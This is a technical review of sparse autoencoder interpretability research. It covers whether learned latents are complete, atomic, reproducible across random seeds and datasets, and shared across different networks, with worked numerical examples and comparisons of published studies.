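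A method called stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete. It adds the contribution of a latent from a larger autoencoder to the output of a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is novel, because it supplies something the smaller dictionary lacks. If the error rises, the latent is redundant. For example, if the smaller dictionary already supplies a vector's full strength of 3 along some direction, a second latent that adds another 3 raises the squared error along that direction from 0 to 9.

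Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity. A latent counted as novel if its similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 in GPT-2, or below 0.4 in Gemma. They chose both thresholds by checking which latents reduced the error, so the boundary between novel and redundant is approximate.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 3.29 and the larger one's was 2.52. Elsewhere, their errors were 2.70 and 2.23. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

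Redundant latents in the larger dictionary had to replace their counterparts in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries when their similarity exceeded a threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. By adding novel latents and swapping the others, they could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were linked to several in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those smaller-dictionary latents.

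The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete. They aren't evidence against a canonical set, because a larger dictionary would also add novel latents if the smaller one had found only half of the true units. The series had no obvious end, since the error was still falling between the two largest dictionaries, from 1.21 to 1.14.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 49,152 directions in another SAE's GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" learned to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions, called meta-latents.

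The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R. The latent for the Android operating system included meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

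The meta-autoencoder explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. If both the directions and the meta-latents were random, the best match among m meta-latents in d dimensions would explain at most about (2 ln m)/d of a direction's variance. With 2,304 meta-latents in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that is 2%, so four meta-latents would explain at most roughly 8%. A more exact calculation gives about 5%. Training the meta-latents to fit random directions would raise this somewhat, but probably not close to 55%, so the directions share a great deal of structure.

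Leask and colleagues also tested whether the parts made sense by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to choose the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers were random latents, so knowing the broad topic would often be enough, as when knowing that the parts concern sport is enough to choose rugby over four unrelated subjects.

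The meta-latents closely resembled latents that an ordinary autoencoder of similar size had learned directly from the network. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with that of the nearest ordinary latent, then retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries contain the directions of latents in small ones.

The decomposition is weaker evidence that there is no single unit for Einstein. If the network has such a unit, absorption would combine it with the broader features that usually accompany it, just as the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S". The meta-autoencoder would then recover the broad features and leave much of the specific part unexplained, because 2,304 meta-latents can't include one for each of 49,152 latents. The 45% of variance it missed could contain these specific parts. The capital E among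 Einstein's components fits this account. A latent can therefore be a compound even if the feature it is supposed to capture is atomic.

### Directions that persist

Peng and colleagues expected more stability because, under their recovery principle, the most common atoms should reappear in every larger dictionary. They trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on vectors from two models that each turn a whole text into a vector, gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used about 90 million vectors from each model.

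Peng and colleagues compared each dictionary with every larger one, pairing directions one-to-one if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. A direction persists if it has a partner in every comparison. At size 4,096, 72.6% of Gemini directions and 69.4% of Nemotron directions persisted in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared the latents' activations across texts instead of their directions, the shares were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

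Random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so chance cannot explain these matches. But the share of directions with a match depends on the starting size. For Gemini, it was 59.2% at size 512 and 48.5% at size 32,768. Growth does not cause all of the loss, because retraining at the same size from another random start gave matches for only 87.0% of the directions at size 4,096 and 54.5% at size 32,768.

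Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. For dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a random persistent latent was more common than a random non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and size.

The same theory predicts that large dictionaries will contain both broad features and their narrower versions. Peng and colleagues tested this on 200,000 English words, and on cities and biological species. For each category, they chose the latent that detected it best on one half of the data, then tested that latent on the other half. Average performance at every level of all three hierarchies was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes.

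For some broad features, performance fell and then rose. The table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" was active on three groups of such words in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Dictionary size | Sparsity level | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96.2% | 87.7% | 99.3% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 23.6% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95.0% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

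At the middle dictionary size, separate latents activated in place of the broad feature on most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Results from that size alone would have suggested that the broad feature had split permanently.

### Pets, dogs and cats

Peng and colleagues explain the disappearance and return with "molecules", their term for learned directions that combine several atoms. Suppose a network has three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat", with perpendicular directions. Every text is about a pet dog or a pet cat, and activates "pet" and either "dog" or "cat" at strength 1. What the autoencoder learns depends on how many latents it can use for these atoms.

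| Latents available | Learned directions | Squared error per text | Is one latent active for every pet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly "pet", with some "dog" and "cat" | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" | 0 | No |
| 3 | "pet", "dog" and "cat" | 0 | Yes |

With a single latent, the autoencoder reconstructs both kinds of text as a pet that is half dog and half cat. With two latents, it can reconstruct both perfectly, but no latent corresponds to "pet". With three latents, it can give each atom its own latent.

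As the table shows, a third latent doesn't reduce the error in this simple case. Separate atoms become useful when their strengths vary. Suppose a text activates "pet" at 2 and "dog" at 1. If two latents may be active, the separate atoms reconstruct it perfectly, while the two molecules together leave a squared error of at least 1/3. If only one latent may be active, the "pet + dog" molecule does better than either atom, leaving an error of 0.5 compared with 1 for "pet", and it still does better than either atom when the dictionary grows.

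Molecules can also explain why some latents mix meanings. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary was active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues approximated its direction by a sum of 17 directions from the largest dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. The sum therefore captures about 95% of the direction's squared length, compared with no more than about 14% for 17 random directions. The five largest positive terms in the sum included separate latents for the word "transform", the film franchise and the electrical device.

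The pet example shows that the persistence test can wrongly match a molecule with an atom. The molecule "pet + dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with "dog", just above the threshold of 0.7, so the test would count "dog" as persisting when one dictionary contains the molecule and the next contains the atom. Comparing activations would not help, because both latents are active on texts about dogs. Even a threshold of 0.8 would match "pet" with the single latent in the first row, since their similarity is 0.816. A persistent direction probably contains something stable, but it need not be a single atom.

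### The wrong sparsity level

When Peng and colleagues gave the small dictionaries the largest dictionary's sparsity level of 128, the temporary loss of broad features disappeared. They infer that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had already shown how this could happen.

They built artificial activation vectors from five perpendicular features, with two active on average. An autoencoder with a sparsity level of 2 recovered all five. They then initialized a second autoencoder with the correct features but lowered its sparsity level to 1.8. Training moved its latents away from the correct directions, and they began to mix features that tended to occur together. When two features rarely occurred together, the latent for each picked up a small negative component of the other. On this account, a latent for French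 poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature, if the two rarely occur together.

Reconstruction error does not reveal the problem. In a larger example with 50 features, about 11 were active at once. When only five latents could be active, a trained autoencoder with mixed directions had an error of 2.73, while the true directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose the dictionary with the lower error would reject the correct one.

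Too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, and the errors were easier to correct. Gradually lowering the number of active latents from 20 to 11 during training still produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many incorrect ones, apparently because the latents had already learned mixed directions that further training did not easily change.

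For real networks, the correct number of active latents is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing the directions within each dictionary, because latents that contain the same features point in similar directions. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity was lowest at the true number. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and probing accuracy peaked at about 200. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents. In some layers the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better at detecting a number that is much too low than at finding the best one.

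Raising the sparsity level (the number of active latents) doesn't improve results on every test. When Peng and colleagues retrained the 4,096-latent dictionaries with 128 active latents instead of 32, the share of persistent directions fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. They conclude that it may be reasonable to raise the sparsity level as the dictionary grows. But this result doesn't fit neatly with their theory, under which the network has one correct level regardless of dictionary size.

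### How far do the two studies conflict?

Leask and colleagues doubt that larger autoencoders will ever yield a canonical set of units, while Peng and colleagues think larger ones will recover more and more atoms. The two groups reached these conclusions under very different conditions.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main networks | GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions | Two text-embedding models, with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions |
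| Dictionary sizes | 768 to 98,304 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Active latents | 35 to 44 on average | 32 to 128, rising with size |
| How sparsity is set | Penalty during training | Fixed number of active latents |
| Main question | Can directions from small dictionaries rebuild those in large ones? | Do directions from small dictionaries reappear in large ones? |

Leask et al. and Peng et al. both found that larger dictionaries keep many directions from smaller ones and add new ones. Both also found latents that combine simpler directions. They use the same similarity threshold of 0.7 for their main comparisons, but Leask et al. call a latent above it redundant, while Peng et al. call it persistent.

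The two studies differ on which dictionary contains the simpler parts. Leask and colleagues break down latents from a large dictionary into directions like those of a small one, and Peng and colleagues do the reverse. Their results are compatible if the large GPT-2 dictionary is in the middle range, where latents such as "Einstein" still include their broader features. The way it was trained makes this plausible, because the number of active latents stayed near 40 while the dictionary grew 128-fold, and a penalty on activation strength keeps favouring combinations as more latents become available.

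For one of the networks, there is direct evidence that the autoencoders had too few active latents. The two Gemma Scope autoencoders that Leask and colleagues stitched together, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, had a little over 40. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure points to about 200 for that layer. Neither study gives a comparable figure for GPT-2 small, a much smaller model that may need fewer.

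The evidence of Leask and colleagues therefore counts strongly against enlarging dictionaries at a nearly constant sparsity level. It is little help in judging whether to raise both together. Peng and colleagues studied that case, but only in models that represent a whole text with one vector, and they list the residual stream of a language model as a next step. Training meta-autoencoders on GPT-2 dictionaries with different sparsity levels would test the two accounts more directly. If "Einstein" is a molecule produced by too few active latents, its components for science and Germany should shrink as the number of active latents rises. If they remain, the case for scaling becomes much weaker.

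Peng and colleagues also have no independent list of atoms. They use the latents of the 131,072-latent dictionary as "empirical proxies" for them. At that size, every latent in their prefix example consists of a single atom by construction, because they are comparing the dictionary with itself. The return of the broad "a" latent is better evidence, since they measured it on words they had labelled independently. Even so, a dictionary of a million latents might divide the proxies again.

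A method would avoid some of this uncertainty if its number of units stopped growing as the dictionary grew. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes such a method, which decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. As more components were made available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with roughly constant sparsity and reconstruction quality. Transcoders used more latents almost in proportion to dictionary size, and a further check showed that the transcoders were splitting existing features instead of finding new ones. A stable count removes one arbitrary choice, but it does not establish that the components are the right ones, because the method's training objective could determine the count.

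## Does the unit come back when the analysis is repeated?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. The seed has nothing to do with the network under study, so a latent that appears with one seed but not another is at least partly a product of the training run. To check for this, researchers train a second autoencoder on the same activation vectors with a different seed. Latents that appear in both autoencoders are said to have seed stability.

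### Matching latents from two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 512 in one run has no particular connection to latent 512 in another. To pair them up, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. They can match each latent with its nearest neighbour, but then several latents may share a partner. To avoid this, they can require one-to-one matches and find the pairing with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

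Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with X and 0.7 with Y, while latent B has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour pairs both with X. One-to-one assignment pairs A with Y and B with X, because their similarities add up to 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the other pairing. In practice, the choice of rule makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules and found that the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

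Most studies count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They match latents twice, once by their encoder weights, which help determine when a latent is active, and once by the directions that the decoder adds. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

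One can also run both autoencoders on the same texts and correlate the latents' activations. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check matches based on directions. The median correlation between stable latents and their partners was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates, so the matched latents did respond to the same text.

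Two training runs can learn similar directions but still activate partly different latents on the same input. When Nelson and colleagues retrained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81. Each autoencoder activated 40 latents per input, but only about 23 of the 40 were the same in both runs.

### How many matches would chance produce?

Since the cosine similarities of random directions in d dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, the best match among m such directions is roughly

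√(2 ln m / d)

For 131,072 directions in 3,072 dimensions, this gives about 0.09. A similarity of 0.7 is almost 39 standard deviations above the average, so random directions would almost never match.

Chance produces much higher similarity scores in spaces with few dimensions. *Position* measures consistency by matching features one-to-one and averaging the absolute similarity of the pairs. In an artificial test with 16 features in eight dimensions, a TopK autoencoder scored 0.97 against the true directions and a standard ReLU autoencoder scored 0.63. Two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard autoencoder did little better than chance.

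Random directions are also too lenient a null model for real networks, because activation vectors vary far more along some directions than others. Two autoencoders will both have latents that lean towards those directions, even if their individual latents have little else in common. If almost all the variation were in 100 of the 3,072 dimensions, the best random match would have a similarity of about 0.4. A single dominant axis can raise the similarity further. Two latents that each have a similarity of 0.84 with that axis have a similarity of about 0.7 with each other, even if their remaining components are unrelated.

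Lim and colleagues built a null model by randomly rotating one of the two dictionaries. The rotation preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other, and no rotated pair reached 0.7. However, it also turns the dictionary away from the axes along which the activations vary most, so it can't show how many matches are due to those axes. A stricter comparison would use random directions with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their frozen decoders.

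Gerasimov and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 network with random weights. In the trained network, a large share of latents reappeared in nearly every run, over a wide range of thresholds. In the random network, that share was far smaller, although its latents could still get high interpretability scores. Stability across seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one in a case where high interpretability scores did not.

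### How many latents return?

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents were shared between two runs with different seeds. For Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents, 42% were shared. They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. The runs used the same data in the same order, so the difference came from the starting weights.

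The overlap fell with more latents or with more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. A very small dictionary leaves less room for runs to differ. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an average of 93.3% of an autoencoder's 15 latents matched across five seeds.

How consistent latents appear when the analysis is repeated depends heavily on the measure and the training. *Position* gives a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, and Paulo and Belrose found 42% for the same model, but the 0.80 is an average similarity that leaves out the encoder, while the 42% is a share of latents. The autoencoders in *Position* also had half as many latents and were trained on a different part of the network, with settings chosen because they gave the highest consistency.

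The design of the autoencoder matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their seed, then calculated how often each latent from one run reappeared in the other 95. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. These are their results for several designs, all with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2:

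| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. At about 60 active latents, the designs that reconstructed the activations better were less repeatable. More training improved repeatability only up to a point, and in the main TopK setting about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

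Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop when many latents were active at once. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other two runs. About 64% were stable with 64 active latents and 56% with 128, but only 3.4% were stable with 256. Most latents in the 256 setting had stopped activating altogether, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. Choosing a separate threshold for each setting did not close the gap.

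The size of the layer may explain this result. Pythia-70M's layers have 512 dimensions, and sparse sums of K directions can be unique only if there are at least 2K dimensions. With 256 active latents (K = 256), the layer only just meets this requirement and has no margin for noise. The result therefore doesn't show that 256 would be too many for a wider network, where allowing more active latents may help to separate mixed features.

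### What are the unstable latents?

Rare latents are less likely to come back. In *Position*, the rarest group of latents had an average similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the most common group. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active on about 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be about spelling and formatting. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them and in 11.3% of those for stable latents.

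A latent can have a clear label and still not reappear in another run. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to unrelated text. A single run may therefore miss many easily interpreted latents.

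Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching off random groups of them. They switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for how rarely unstable latents are active. Reconstruction and the model's predictions still worsened much less than when they switched off the stable ones, so most unstable latents individually contribute little.

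As a group, unstable latents have more in common across runs than their individual directions suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main dimensions spanned by one run's unstable latents captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as its own. They suggest that different runs often divide the same region of activation space along different axes.

That region is large, which limits what we can conclude. The directions spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank (59–65% of the total). A random direction would have, on average, 60% of its squared length inside a 460-dimensional subspace of that layer. The experiment is good evidence that unstable latents are not random noise, but it does not identify small multidimensional units like the weekday circle.

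Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. The best predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for different runs to end up with different directions. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run has to cover.

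Alternatively, many crowded latents may be stable mixtures. According to Peng and colleagues, latents cluster when each combines a shared atom with a more specific one. If that explains the crowding here, some of the most repeatable latents would be mixtures. In Lim and colleagues' activation check, the matched latents responded to the same tokens, but so would two copies of the same mixture.

### When the most important latents don't return

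Results for random groups of latents can hide a few extreme cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked latents by how much switching off each one worsened a language model's predictions. In five of ten models, 5–11% of the 50 most important latents reappeared with another seed, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

They traced this to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few dimensions that can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single axis. One latent could represent that axis, but so could several latents that each point partly along it. For example, if the component along the axis is (10, 0), one latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 reconstructs it. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength about 8.33, also reconstruct it because their second coordinates cancel.

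A TopK autoencoder isn't penalized for the greater total strength of the second solution, so different runs can settle on different pairs. Switching off one member of a pair leaves (5, −6.67), which has a large sideways error. That error makes the latent look important, even though the same autoencoder could have done without it. In four models, removing only the sideways part did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

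Delisle and Tan confirmed the explanation by adding a penalty on activation strength. In GPT-2, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. Removing the dominant axis before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Even after this correction, only 44–68% of latents across the whole dictionary reappeared.

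These results are compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues. The latents that divide up the dominant axis make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they have little effect on averages over random groups. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and repeatability across all latents. But researchers often choose latents from the top of an importance ranking, where the average is a poor guide to repeatability.

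### Changing the training data

Repeating an analysis with less data tests whether the first run used enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. A researcher who stopped training once reconstruction levelled off would therefore stop while individual latents were still changing.

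After training on only 5 million tokens, 67% of latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, although most of these pairs had low similarity. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as an early stage of learning the same latents, but it may instead result from shared starting weights. In two of their three printed examples, the paired latents have the same index in both dictionaries, such as latent 2782 with latent 2782. This would almost never happen if the runs had started from different random weights. One of those two pairs had a similarity below 0.2.

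Training on different texts is a stronger test, because it can reveal latents that depend on one collection. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five sets of text, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Depending on the pair of datasets, 26–59% of latents had a match in the other autoencoder when compared by direction, and 22–61% when compared by activations. Latents that were common in both datasets were more likely to match.

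The principal components of each dataset served as a comparison. At most 15% of them matched, and the median was 1%. Similar data therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will return similar directions. But principal components are a weak baseline for this test, because they have to be perpendicular, and when two of them have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate both.

Differences in the data may explain only part of the disagreement between the autoencoders. In their main GPT-2 experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues kept the text, dictionary size and sparsity level the same across runs, and on average about a quarter of the latents from one run still had no match in another. So some of the latents that failed to match across datasets would probably have failed to match on identical text too.

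StefanHex's example of a latent that comes from the analyst's data was one that depends on Wikipedia's citation style. A latent that appears whether or not the dataset includes Wikipedia can't depend on that style, but it could still reflect a regularity found in almost all text, such as common word endings. Training autoencoders on a network with random weights, using the same pairs of datasets, would show how many matches the text alone produces.

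### Making autoencoders more consistent

*Position* recommends that researchers routinely report consistency and choose designs that improve it. The methods proposed so far have different drawbacks. The ReLU autoencoders in the table above were the most repeatable but reconstructed the activations least well. Putting the latents in a fixed order can make the first ones more consistent and the rest less so. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained ordered dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The earliest latents were more consistent than those in a comparable design, but the average over the whole dictionary was lower.

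A penalty on the autoencoder's weights can greatly increase the share of live latents that recur when the analysis is repeated, partly by reducing the number of live latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied such a penalty to TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting with 40 active latents, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. If the share in that setting rose from 2% to 35%, the number of shared latents rose only from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with 1,500 latents would learn similar ones.

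Nelson and colleagues tried to make both the directions and the active latents more consistent across runs. On artificial data, their full method raised the overlap between the latents active in two runs from 0.11 to nearly 1. On Pythia-160M, the same method gave an overlap of 0.38, slightly below the 0.40 of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Simply allowing latents to have negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.63 but made reconstruction somewhat worse. A method's success on data with known sparse structure is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on a real network.

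Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that had reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. Some latents became less repeatable during that training, which suggests that directions with low seed stability can still be useful for reconstruction.

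### Repeatable artefacts and unstable units

A method can return the same wrong answer every time it is run. Principal component analysis has no random start, so it always returns the same directions on the same data, whether or not the network uses them. An autoencoder with a fixed seed and a fixed order of training data would do the same. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between those autoencoders may partly come from their starting weights. Most of the seed experiments above also kept the data in the same order, which probably makes matches more likely.

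Changing the seed and the data order would not remove a bias in the training objective. If a sparsity penalty favours compounds such as "blue square", it favours them in every run. The high seed stability of ReLU autoencoders is therefore weak evidence that they find the network's own units.

A real unit can also fail the test if it has two dimensions. Suppose a network uses a plane in which every direction is equally important. Latents can't have negative strengths, so an autoencoder needs at least three to cover the plane. One run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets can reconstruct every point perfectly, but each latent's closest counterpart in the other run is 60 degrees away. Their similarity is 0.5, so none of the latents match at a threshold of 0.7.

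Gerasimov and colleagues produced this kind of failure with artificial data. They built 32-dimensional activation vectors from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The latents for the other 80 directions reappeared in almost every run and closely matched them. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane was in the data for every run.

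Having too many latents can also lower consistency without making the correct ones worse. In another artificial experiment, from *Position*, an autoencoder had 160 latents for 80 true features. Its latents scored 0.95 against the true directions, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. The second score is lower because it averages over all 160 latents, including surplus ones that have no feature to represent, while the first uses only the 80 best matches.

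When individual latents don't match across runs, researchers can compare the subspaces that groups of latents span. In the example with three latents, the two runs span the same plane. This comparison needs its own chance level, because a random direction in d dimensions has on average r/d of its squared length inside an r-dimensional subspace. For a plane in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that is 0.3%. If the latents for the days of the week spanned the same plane in every run, that would be strong evidence that the plane is a structure in the activations, even if no single latent matched across runs.

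## Does the unit appear in other networks?

Retraining an autoencoder on the same network tests the method, but a latent that reappears each time could still depend on that network's random starting weights. Researchers therefore look for the same unit in a network with different starting weights, architecture or training data. Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same units. By Wimsatt's standard, a match between two networks is stronger evidence than a match between two autoencoders trained on the same network, if the two networks are independent.

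### Four grades of transfer

Activation vectors from two networks may have different numbers of entries. Even if the numbers match, the first entry of one vector doesn't correspond to the first entry of the other. Cosine similarity between directions in the two networks is therefore meaningless without a map between their activation spaces. Researchers have compared networks in several other ways, some of which support much stronger claims than others.

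| Grade | What the networks share | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry | They place the same inputs near each other | Compare distances or nearest neighbours |
| Matching unit | Each has a unit that is active on the same inputs | Correlate the units' activations |
| Translatable direction | A map carries a direction from one space to the other, where it still works | Use the translated direction to detect or change the feature |
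| Same causal role | Later layers use the unit in the same way | Intervene on the unit in both networks |

Two networks can have identical geometry without a single matching neuron. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that vary independently and by equal amounts, and a second network has the same activation vectors after a random rotation. The distances between vectors are unchanged, but each neuron in the second network is a mixture of all 1,000 in the first, and its best match has a correlation of only about 0.1. Autoencoders can still find matching directions if the vectors are sparse sums, because the rotation turns those directions along with the vectors.

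Matching units don't guarantee similar geometry either. Peng and colleagues suggest that two models could share the strengths of their features (z) and differ only in the directions (A and A′), so that one computes Az and the other A′z. Suppose both models have a "cat" unit and a "dog" unit, each active at strength 1 on texts about that animal. The representations of a cat text and a dog text are 1.41 apart if the two directions are perpendicular, but only 1 apart if the angle between them is 60 degrees.

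### From matching neurons to Plato

Early work looked for matching neurons. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained image classifiers with the same design from different random starts and paired their neurons by correlation. Some neurons had counterparts in several networks, while others had none. Groups of neurons often spanned the same subspace in different networks even when the individual neurons did not match. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023) found matching neurons in vision models with different designs and tasks, including classifiers and image generators. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal.

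In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, a broader claim about whole representations. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model processes images and another processes text. Their evidence concerned the geometry of the representations and did not identify matching units.

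### Correcting the similarity scores

That evidence has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison on 1,024 images with matching texts, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They found that some common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated.

One cause is width. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other and gives a score from 0 to 1. For pure noise with d dimensions and n inputs, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). The ratio of dimensions to inputs in this experiment ranged from 0.19 to 8, so noise would score between about 0.16 and 0.89. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the baseline but does not remove the effect of width.

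Depth can also inflate the score, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the search for the best layers, and took the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or 0 if the raw score s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

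After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the capability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a different measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that both models agree on, stayed at about 0.85. The chance level for this share is about 1%, whatever the width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on distances, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They write that the global trend "largely disappears", which is slightly too strong for a remaining correlation of 0.45.

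*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It links all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that appear in both models' trees. Agreement on the links remained after calibration and generally rose with capability, but it weakened when the lengths of the links also had to agree.

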